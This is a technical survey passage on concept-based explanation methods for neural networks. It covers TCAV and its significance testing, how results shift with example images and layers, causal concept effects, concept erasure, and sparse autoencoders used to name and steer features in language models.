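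TCAV therefore shares the gradient's problem with flat regions. If the logit is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, as in the earlier saturation example, and both activations are 1, the derivative is zero along every CAV, so the image counts against every concept. Schrouff and colleagues also note that a positive derivative counts the same whether moving along the CAV raises the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

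The choice of layer also affects which values the score can take. At the last layer before the logits, $h_c$ is usually linear, so its gradient is the same for every image. All the derivatives for one CAV then have the same sign, and its score can only be 0 or 1. A score between 0 and 1 requires some non-linear processing above the chosen layer.

The gradient that the method shares with saliency doesn't depend on the CAV, so a user can compute it once per image and layer, then reuse it for any number of concepts. Most of the remaining computation is in training the classifiers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) rates the amount of computation as moderate, with one classifier per concept and layer, but the method's significance test multiplies the number of classifiers.

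### Repeating the test with new random images

A linear classifier can usually find some boundary between two small sets of pictures, even if both sets are random. The resulting direction doesn't represent a meaningful concept in that case, but it still yields a TCAV score. In a layer where all the gradients are alike, that score will be 0 or 1, so a single run could easily make a meaningless concept look strongly influential.

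Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures and a new set of random pictures each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s_T/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average of the $n$ scores and $s_T$ is their standard deviation. The average is well above 0.5 for a concept that consistently raises the logit and well below 0.5 for one that consistently lowers it. In one experiment, some CAVs for "dotted" gave high scores for zebras in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and the test removed this misleading result.

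The value 0.5 comes from symmetry. If a classifier separates one random set from another, swapping the sets reverses the CAV and the sign of every derivative. Over many runs the scores should therefore average 0.5, provided no derivative is exactly zero. If 20% of the images have a zero gradient, they never count as positive, and the scores of random CAVs average only 0.4. Schrouff and colleagues, who include Been Kim, report that the published code, unlike the paper, compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5, which avoids this problem.

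With hundreds of runs, the test can detect very small departures from chance. For example, if 500 scores have an average of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average is three standard errors above 0.5. The result is significant, even though the concept raises the logit for only slightly more than half of the images. Someone who tests many concepts will also find some significant by chance, and Schrouff and colleagues recommend correcting for this.

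Repeating the test also cannot reveal a fault in the concept pictures, such as grass in most of the striped examples, because every run uses the same ones. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) later described CAVs themselves as inconsistent across layers, entangled with other concepts and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

At five hundred runs per concept and layer, testing ten concepts in three layers requires 15,000 classifiers. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how best to divide a limited number of random pictures between runs. They proved that the variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures. To their surprise, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as the number of pictures grew.

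This happens because the score counts signs. In the example, a fifth zebra photograph with the gradient (0.8, −0.6) would have a derivative of exactly zero along (0.6, 0.8). Any error in the CAV, however small, would make that derivative positive or negative, so the score would jump between 3/5 and 4/5. Training the CAV on more pictures would make the error smaller but wouldn't stop the jumps.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend many runs with a modest number of random pictures each, because averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$. Schnoor and colleagues disagree. They would train one CAV on all the pictures and replace the hard votes with soft ones. In their model, this matches the average of the repeated runs with about a third less variance. But the model assumes that errors in the CAV are normally distributed, and the soft votes require estimating the size of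 those errors.

### Comparing one concept with another

A CAV that separates striped pictures from random ones may represent "has a repeated pattern" as much as "striped". To remove what related concepts have in common, Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, which use pictures of another concept, such as dots, in place of the random ones.

The two kinds of CAV can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose one of two units responds to any pattern and the other distinguishes stripes from dots. The average activation is (1, 1) for striped pictures, (1, −1) for dotted ones and (0, 0) for random ones. If we compute each CAV as the difference between averages, scaled to length 1, the ordinary CAV for stripes is (0.71, 0.71) and the relative CAV for stripes against dots is (0, 1). If the gradient of a logit is (1, −0.5), the logit's derivative is about 0.35 along the ordinary CAV and −0.5 along the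 relative one. So adding stripes to a plain surface raises the logit, but changing dots into stripes lowers it.

A relative score depends on which concepts are compared. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV, so a score of 0.9 for one implies 0.1 for the other (unless some derivatives are zero). The two scores show which concept the network favors over the other, but they give little evidence of whether either matters much compared with everything else in the image.

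### Captions with a known answer

These scores are hard to check on an ordinary network, because nobody knows which concepts it uses. Kim and colleagues built a test case in which they could find out approximately. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each picture. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the class correctly. In others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption with a set probability. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of caption noise.

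A network trained this way could recognise a cab from the picture, the caption or both. Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions. They concluded that a network had used the picture if its accuracy stayed high, and the caption if its accuracy collapsed. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class, using images of the class for the picture concept and captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels for the caption concept.

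For cabs, both the accuracy test and the TCAV scores indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the networks differed. Accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture concept both rose as the captions became noisier.

The cucumber result is more informative, since a method that always favoured pictures would have passed the cab test. But high accuracy without captions shows only that the picture was sufficient, because a network that used both picture and caption could still do well without the caption. Captions are also unusually easy to isolate as a concept, because they look nothing like the rest of the picture and always mean the same thing.

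In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used controls closer to medical practice. They trained 16 classifiers of skin images, each to detect one of four features that dermatologists look for, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels. They matched the training images so that the other features they measured differed little between images with and without the target feature. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the target feature had the highest average score and differed significantly from random CAVs.

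The method passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. It failed for all four vision transformers and for one of the 12 convolutional networks. Four classifiers shared each target feature, so the 16 results are not fully independent.

The results also depended on the software. With the default settings of Captum, a popular package, TCAV identified none of the three matched controls that Rahman and colleagues tried. Almost 96% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, which leaves little basis for ranking concepts.

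### The study of people reading saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also showed 50 online workers saliency maps from two of the caption networks, one trained with always-correct captions and one with entirely random ones. Each worker saw maps for a single network, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For each class and method, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers read the maps correctly only 52% of the time.

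In more than half of the conditions, either the two ratings did not differ significantly or the workers chose the wrong concept. Whenever one of the two saliency methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not. The workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This is good evidence that people misread such maps, but it isn't a fair comparison with TCAV. Kim and colleagues compared workers' impressions of heatmaps with TCAV scores, which rank the two concepts directly. None of the workers had to interpret those scores. The researchers could have given another group the TCAV scores and asked the same questions. They could also have left people out and compared the TCAV scores with the total saliency inside and outside the caption, since the maps may have contained the right information in a form that was hard to see.

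Schrouff and colleagues later showed concept scores to people, though for a different task. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". One group received no explanation, another saw how concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" affected the class as a whole, and a third also saw concept scores for each picture. The scores came from a method that combines CAVs with integrated gradients.

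| Explanation | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Concept scores for the class | 28 | 65% |
| Concept scores for the class and for each picture | 23 | 82% |

Scores for the class alone did not help, which is a problem for the idea that people will understand a network better simply because its explanation uses familiar concepts. But the task was about individual pictures, many of them unusual, and a class-wide score can't show how a particular animal differs from a typical zebra. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the study may not suit global explanations.

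### Biases in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues also applied relative TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks already trained on ImageNet. Some results matched common sense: red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. "Arms" scored higher than other concepts for dumbbells. Earlier work had suggested this connection, because an image generated to strongly activate the dumbbell class showed an arm holding the weight.

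Other results pointed to social bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network was trained with gender or race labels. The ping-pong result supports an observation Stock and Cissé made in 2017 by looking at examples. Race had a stronger effect in layers close to the output, while textures such as stripes already had an effect in earlier layers.

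These findings show why letting the user choose the concept is useful. Someone could look at hundreds of saliency maps of aprons without thinking to ask about gender. But these networks had no ground truth, and agreement with common sense shows only that a result is plausible. The "female" direction may also include whatever else distinguished those pictures, such as clothing or setting.

The sign count may exaggerate such effects as well. In a different network, Schrouff and colleagues found TCAV scores of 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender in the class "basketball", close to the score of 1 for the ball. With their combined method, which accounts for the size of each effect, the ball had the largest effect, and the scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of meaningless directions. They caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

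Kim and colleagues also used CAVs to sort photographs by how closely their activations aligned with a concept, such as pictures of doctors by "lab coat". A user can then check by eye whether the CAV represents the intended concept. In another test, they altered images to make a network classify them as zebras. The network labelled what was essentially random noise "zebra" every time, but the pattern of TCAV scores differed from that of real zebras. They suggest that unusual scores might help detect manipulated images, though two sets of altered images are far too few to show that this defence works.

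### Diabetic retinopathy

The medical example in the TCAV paper is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment, and Kim and colleagues tested whether the network was sensitive to the same signs.

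For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores, and a sign irrelevant to the diagnosis had a low one. For grade 1, the network departed from medical practice, since a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score. The network often misclassified grade 1 cases as grade 2, which is consistent with this score. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less importance for grade 1.

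The grade 1 result is stronger evidence than the grade 4 result. A network can agree with doctors for the wrong reasons, but at grade 1 the scores differed from doctors' judgment in a way that matched a separately measured fault in the network. Kim and colleagues did not test whether retraining the network to rely less on the sign would reduce the errors, so the explanation of those errors remains a hypothesis.

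## What can make a concept test misleading

TCAV repeats its test with new random pictures but keeps the same concept pictures and layer. Replacing either can change the result, even if the CAV accurately recognises the concept in unseen pictures.

### Changing the example pictures

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trained CAVs for 32 concepts in a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, separately on two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs were fairly accurate on both collections, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. For "rock" the similarity was −0.02.

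Two accurate CAVs can be perpendicular if a layer contains the same information twice. Suppose two units have an activation of 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 for everything else. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then identify dogs equally well. If the gradient of a logit is (1, −1), the derivative is 1 along the first direction and −1 along the second, so dogs appear to support the class with one CAV and count against it with the other. Low similarity between CAVs makes such reversals possible but doesn't show how common they are.

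Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections cause the CAVs to differ. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Two other concept methods were also sensitive to the choice of collection. One assigns concepts to individual neurons, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels, such as "pool table" from ADE20k and "horse" from Pascal. The other explained the class "hockey arena" using the concepts "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

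To fix this, they propose using examples that resemble the network's training data, although they concede that few collections have concept labels. They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. One method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", all of which were harder for a classifier to recognise than a bathroom. This makes the explanation suspect but doesn't prove it wrong, because several unreliable clues can be reliable together.

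### Changing the layer

*Explaining Explainability* examines when a push along a CAV in one layer has the same effect as a push along a CAV in a later layer. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the CAVs. The pushes are equivalent if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every activation } a$$

The paper proves that this requires $f$ to be linear, apart from a term that repeats with every step of $v_1$. A single ReLU breaks the condition. Adding 1 to its input $a$ raises its output by 1 when $a = 2$ but has no effect when $a = -3$, so no single $v_2$ matches both cases.

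TCAV scores can differ between layers. Elements is a collection of artificial images in which researchers control the colour, texture and shape of every object. In a test on these images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to favour "tiger" in a late layer but had no detectable influence in earlier ones.

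At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 14% of those in ResNet-50. The layers were evenly split for 5.5% and 2.1%, respectively. The paper recommends testing several layers, which reveals a conflict but doesn't show which layer's result to trust.

### Mixed concepts and positions

A CAV may represent more than its label suggests. *Explaining Explainability* trained networks on different versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. The CAVs were slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and almost the same when red and triangles always occurred together. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other tended to point in opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

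In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to the label. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the paper considers it unlikely that the network used colour. Red was not necessary for correct classification, but it may still have slightly raised the logit, which would be reasonable when every red object is a triangle. The paper recommends comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting scores.

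A CAV can also encode position. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the right, the CAV may represent "stripes on the right". In a convolutional network, one can check this by arranging the CAV's numbers in the layer's grid and measuring their size at each position. CAVs trained on stripes in different positions can also show whether the network's response to stripes depends on where they are. It did for the class "striped triangles on the left", where CAVs trained on left-hand stripes had high scores, while those trained on right-hand stripes often scored no differently from random CAVs.

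The paper's medical example, a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin, shows that a faulty test can look convincing. CAVs for the signs that dermatologists look for were only 50–65% accurate when random pictures were used for contrast. Using pictures that specialists had marked as lacking the sign raised this to 60–75%. But CAVs with opposite meanings, such as those for regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to the CAVs for any other concept, perhaps because they shared the same contrast pictures.

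Yet the TCAV scores made medical sense. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, and many scores agreed across layers. The paper nevertheless concludes that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores. The CAVs for rulers, which appear in some of the photographs, were much more accurate, but their scores indicated that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely at one layer and less likely at another.

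### Tampering with the examples

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* shows that someone can also distort a test deliberately, without touching the network or the images it classifies. The attack alters each concept picture $x_i$ so that its activations move towards a chosen point $\mu$:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \big\| f(x_i + \delta) - \mu \big\|$$

Here $f$ gives the activations at one layer, and the limit lets each pixel value change by at most about 3% of its range. To make corgis look important for the class "honeycomb", the attacker sets $\mu$ to the average activation of honeycombed textures. The examples still look like corgis, but their CAV now points towards honeycomb. After this attack, the average derivative along the corgi CAV rose in every layer tested, and the same happened with pictures of dumbbells and bubbly textures.

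Another version of the attack hides a real connection between a concept and a class by moving the concept's example pictures towards the average of unrelated pictures. In one layer of the InceptionV1 classifier, this reduced the average derivative of "zebra" along the CAV for stripes from 0.90 to 0.39. Pictures altered for InceptionV1 also lowered the scores on two networks with different architectures, so an attacker may not need access to the network under test.

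Random noise in the examples lowered the same derivative from 0.90 to 0.62, so poor pictures can weaken a result even without an attacker. The paper recommends better security around the examples, which matters most for collections that many people reuse. A record of the original files would expose later tampering, but not changes made before the record was created.

### Readable or used

TCAV's derivative is meant to distinguish the concepts a network uses from those merely detectable in its activations. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), by Goyal, Feder, Been Kim and others, explains how this can fail when concepts occur together. It gives the hypothetical example of a bicycle classifier trained on photographs in which bicycles and cars often appear together.

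Suppose one unit responds to cars and another to bicycles, and the "bicycle" logit equals the second unit's activation. The logit's gradient with respect to the two units is then (0, 1). A classifier can identify cars perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the logit. If the CAV for "car" is (1, 0), the logit's derivative along it is zero, and TCAV correctly shows no influence.

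Now suppose that many of the car pictures also show bicycles. Their average activation is (0.8, 0.6) and the average for random pictures is (0, 0), so the difference gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). The logit's derivative along this CAV is 0.6 for every image, so the TCAV score for "car" is 1. But moving along the CAV adds some bicycle as well as some car, and editing the cars out of the photographs would leave the logit unchanged.

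### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues therefore measure what happens when the concept itself changes:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept while everything else stays the same, as in the edited restaurant reviews.

The test used images of a single coloured bar, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. Recolouring each bar made it possible to calculate the true effect of colour. The table shows results for networks trained on different mixtures of colours.

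| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect of colour | Estimated effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

In another case, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red. The network still ignored colour, but the TCAV score was 1. The high scores in the last three rows of the table are weaker evidence against TCAV, because those networks did use colour and the score doesn't measure the size of an effect.

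Nobody can recolour or remove a concept this cleanly in ordinary photographs. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept, and used these pairs to get the estimates in the table. The method also worked fairly well on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object, the true effect was 0.69 and the estimate was 0.65. A second version, which edits existing images, was less accurate, estimating 0.04 in the case where the true effect of colour was 0.39.

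The definition assumes that one concept can change alone, which is impossible if adding it necessarily removes another. The estimate also assumes that the generator can change one concept without changing others. If it adds a car whenever it adds a bicycle, the correlation that affected the CAV now affects the generator instead. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that a meaningless random label has almost no effect, and in their test the effect was 0.003. They stress that passing this check doesn't prove that the other estimates are correct.

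### Concepts that cause other concepts

Holding everything else fixed isn't always what people want. Someone who asks how age affects a face classifier may want to include the grey hair that comes with age. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, add a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. A generator then turns each changed set of concepts into an image, and the classifier labels it. For a concept that is either present or absent, they calculate the probability of sufficiency:

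$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(\hat{y}_{do(z=1)} = 1 \mid z = 0,\ \hat{y} = 0\big)$$

This is the probability that adding concept $z$ would have changed the prediction $\hat{y}$ from 0 to 1, among images that had neither.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "young" and "attractive". In networks trained on it, giving people grey hair changed 32% of "young" predictions to "old", while adding glasses changed only 0.2%. Grey hair had a much larger effect for men (58%) than for women (18%).

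For the network that predicts attractiveness, the results differed sharply from TCAV's. The table covers people the network classified as unattractive, but the probabilities are only for the young people among them, while the TCAV scores include all ages.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
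| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. TCAV counts any increase in the logit, however small, whereas the probability of sufficiency counts only changes large enough to alter the prediction. Thinner eyebrows might raise the logit slightly for every face without changing any predictions. This explains the result for arched eyebrows less well, because removing them changed the prediction more often than adding them did. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the CAV.

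The sufficiency figures are not ground truth either. The generator produced relatively poor images with grey hair, which may have affected the classifier. The figures also depend on the causal model, which was built partly from correlations in the data, using a language model to determine which concept caused which. Adding makeup was sufficient for 41% of young women when the causal model allowed makeup to alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and for 35% when it treated the concepts as independent. Bjøru and colleagues warn that for rare cases, two causal models that both fit the data can give opposite explanations.

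### Erasing a concept from the activations

With erasure, researchers can test a concept without generating images. They remove the concept from the activations at one layer, then run the rest of the network to see whether the prediction changes. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. But the later layers are usually nonlinear, so they may still be able to recover the concept.

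Erasing one concept without disturbing others is difficult when their directions overlap. Suppose an image has the activation (3, 1), the direction for "striped" is (1, 0) and the direction for "grass" is (0.8, 0.6). The strength of each concept, measured by the dot product, is 3. Removing the striped component changes the activation to (0, 1). This reduces the strength of "striped" to 0, but it also reduces the strength of "grass" to 0.6, so a change in the prediction could be due to either concept.

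*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) proposes an erasure method that sets the strength of the erased concepts to zero and keeps all the others fixed. In this example, the method gives (0, 5), where "grass" still has a strength of 3. But this activation is further from the original than (0, 1), and the network may never produce anything like it in normal use.

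### Minimal sets of concepts

Erasing concepts one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, such as a harbour and the open sea in pictures of ships. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of concept sets, each containing only concepts it needs. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction.

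Strictly, an abductive set must preserve the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased, but 200 concepts have too many combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction, so that one run with all the other concepts erased is enough. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the prediction. Suppose stripes add 1 to the lead of "zebra" over its rivals, a mane adds 1 and spots subtract 1.5, for a total lead of 0.5. With stripes alone, the lead is 1, so stripes appear sufficient. Restoring the spots but not the mane lowers the lead to −0.5 and changes the prediction.

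The tests covered three types of network, using photographs of animals and objects and satellite images. One image could have hundreds of minimal sets of concepts, but a few sets recurred across images. In each of the four cases described in most detail, five or fewer sets covered every image with at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more images than larger sets did. For some photographs of deer, "forest" was sufficient by itself, which suggests that the network relied on the background.

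Other results are harder to believe. For CLIP, a network trained on images and text, the most common explanations included "fairy" and "coal" for satellite pictures of crops, and a combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" for ships. CLIP may respond to something that ships and sausages share, or the direction for "sausage" may represent something else in photographs of ships, since the concept directions came from CLIP's encoding of short captions. Erasure shows that a direction matters to the prediction but doesn't show whether its label is right.

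### The choice of vocabulary

The causal methods can separate concepts the network uses from those that can only be read from its activations, provided that they change only the intended concept. Methods that alter the image need no CAV, so they avoid conflicts between layers, but they still need labelled examples to train the generator. Erasure still depends on a layer and on concept directions, so it has most of the problems of CAVs.

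A concept test can cover only the concepts on its list. For example, CelebA has 40 labels, and Bjøru and colleagues used a few that correlated strongly with the class. If two properties usually occur together and only one is on the list, the generator may change both, and the effect of the unlisted property will then be mistaken for an effect of the listed one. The researchers warn against choosing only the concepts that a network ought to use, because this could hide the behaviour that an audit should find.

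A missing concept can also make an erasure test misleading. Canizales and colleagues' method leaves untouched any part of the activation that no listed concept describes. "Forest" might therefore be sufficient for "deer" only in combination with unlisted information. Another erasure method, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activation entirely from listed concepts. With VGG19 networks, this often changed the prediction before any concept had been erased, so the rebuilt activation had lost information that affected the prediction.

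A longer list of concepts reduces this risk but is harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to mark which concepts were present in a picture. Participants found 72% of those present when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32.

A network may use concepts that no one thinks to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. It also cites image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A researcher could correctly measure how fins, scales and water affect such a model without discovering that it uses fingers.

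## Finding concepts without labelled examples

Researchers can find unexpected concepts, such as the fingers in photographs of fish, by looking for patterns in a network's activations and then naming them. People still have to interpret the patterns, but they don't have to guess which concepts to test.

### Clustering and factorising parts of images

Ghorbani and colleagues published an early method of this kind, ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), in 2019. ACE takes photographs of one class, such as zebras, and cuts each into segments of similar colour and texture, at several sizes. It enlarges every segment to the size the network expects and records the activations at one layer. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activations. One group might contain patches of striped coat and another patches of dry grass. Each group supplies the examples for a CAV, and TCAV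 scores the concept's influence on the class. A person names the concept by looking at the segments.

ACE chooses the examples automatically, but an isolated segment is an unusual input because the space around it has to be filled. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConEx* that a plain filling creates artificial edges, which distort the activations. Clustering also puts each segment in only one group, so a striped leg counts as either "stripes" or "leg".

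CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows a part of an image to contain several concepts. It cuts crops from images of a class and puts their activations, which must not be negative, into a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices, also without negative numbers, whose product is close to $A$:

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept's direction in activation space, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Suppose the direction for stripes is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for legs is (0, 1, 1). A crop with the activation (2, 3, 1) then contains two units of stripes and one of legs. To measure each concept's importance, CRAFT varies these amounts and calculates how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. If a concept seems to mix several things, the user can repeat the factorisation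 at an earlier layer.

The user still has to choose how many concepts to look for. Choosing too few may merge stripes and legs into one concept, while choosing too many may split stripes into several. The directions also may not match anything a person would recognise.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) classes both this kind of factorisation and sparse autoencoders as dictionary learning. Both methods rebuild each activation from a list of directions. A sparse autoencoder usually learns a much longer list, often tens of thousands of directions, from general text rather than from examples of one class.

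The list is so long because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two units represents three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is about (−1, 1.73). The first unit would also be at −1 if the third feature were present instead at the same strength, so that unit's value alone isn't enough to identify the feature.

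The encoder turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths $z$, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = f\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a function such as a ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

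averaged over many activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features.

Without the penalty in the second term, the example would have no unique solution. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 3, 1) give the same activation as (0, 2, 0). The penalty is lower for (0, 2, 0) because its strengths add up to 2 instead of 5. But the penalty also pulls every strength towards zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the second feature has a strength of 1.95 instead of 2. Newer designs avoid this by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features (TopK and BatchTopK) or by leaving a feature's strength unchanged once it passes a threshold (JumpReLU).

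In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose layers produce 2,304 numbers for each token. The autoencoders had 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were active at a time. Training one took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

Researchers can also use a feature to steer a model. They set the feature's strength $z_j$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

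$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction. Unlike TCAV's derivative, which describes only a tiny push, steering makes a large one and runs the rest of the network.

### Naming the features

Naming 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so another language model usually does it. For each of 200 features per autoencoder, Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that most activated the feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and predicted which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Half of those passages activated it, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

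A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show how the feature affects the output, which can be a very different matter. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues removed features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet one at a time on two example prompts. The size of the effect had a correlation of only 0.12 with how active the feature was, but about 0.81 with an attribution based on gradients.

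Gradients are therefore a quick way to find features worth testing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes such a search in GPT-2, using an autoencoder with 131,072 features. The researchers wrote a prompt, chose words the model might write next, and ranked the features by activation multiplied by the gradient of the difference between those words' logits. This quickly turned up a profanity feature. Steering it to negative values made the model swear much less, although it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt.

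### Comparisons with supervised methods

Simpler methods have often done better than sparse autoencoders when someone can name the concept in advance. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect and steer concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Taking the difference between average activations, which is the simplest way to compute a CAV, was among the best methods for detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

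Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar conclusion in 2025 when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the model's activations did better than autoencoder features, particularly on prompts unlike the training data, and the team scaled back its work on autoencoders. This is strong evidence against using an autoencoder where labelled examples are available. It is weaker evidence against using one to discover new concepts, because a probe can only be trained to detect a concept that someone has already thought of.

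In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders because it relied on poor feature names. They named features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag as its name if the feature was active in many posts with that tag and few without it. They then dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the best 50 pairs of features and tags.

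They scored steering as *AxBench* does. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the three ratings are combined into a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + 1/r_3}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a rating of 0 on any of the three gives a score of 0. A text that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, even if it is well written.

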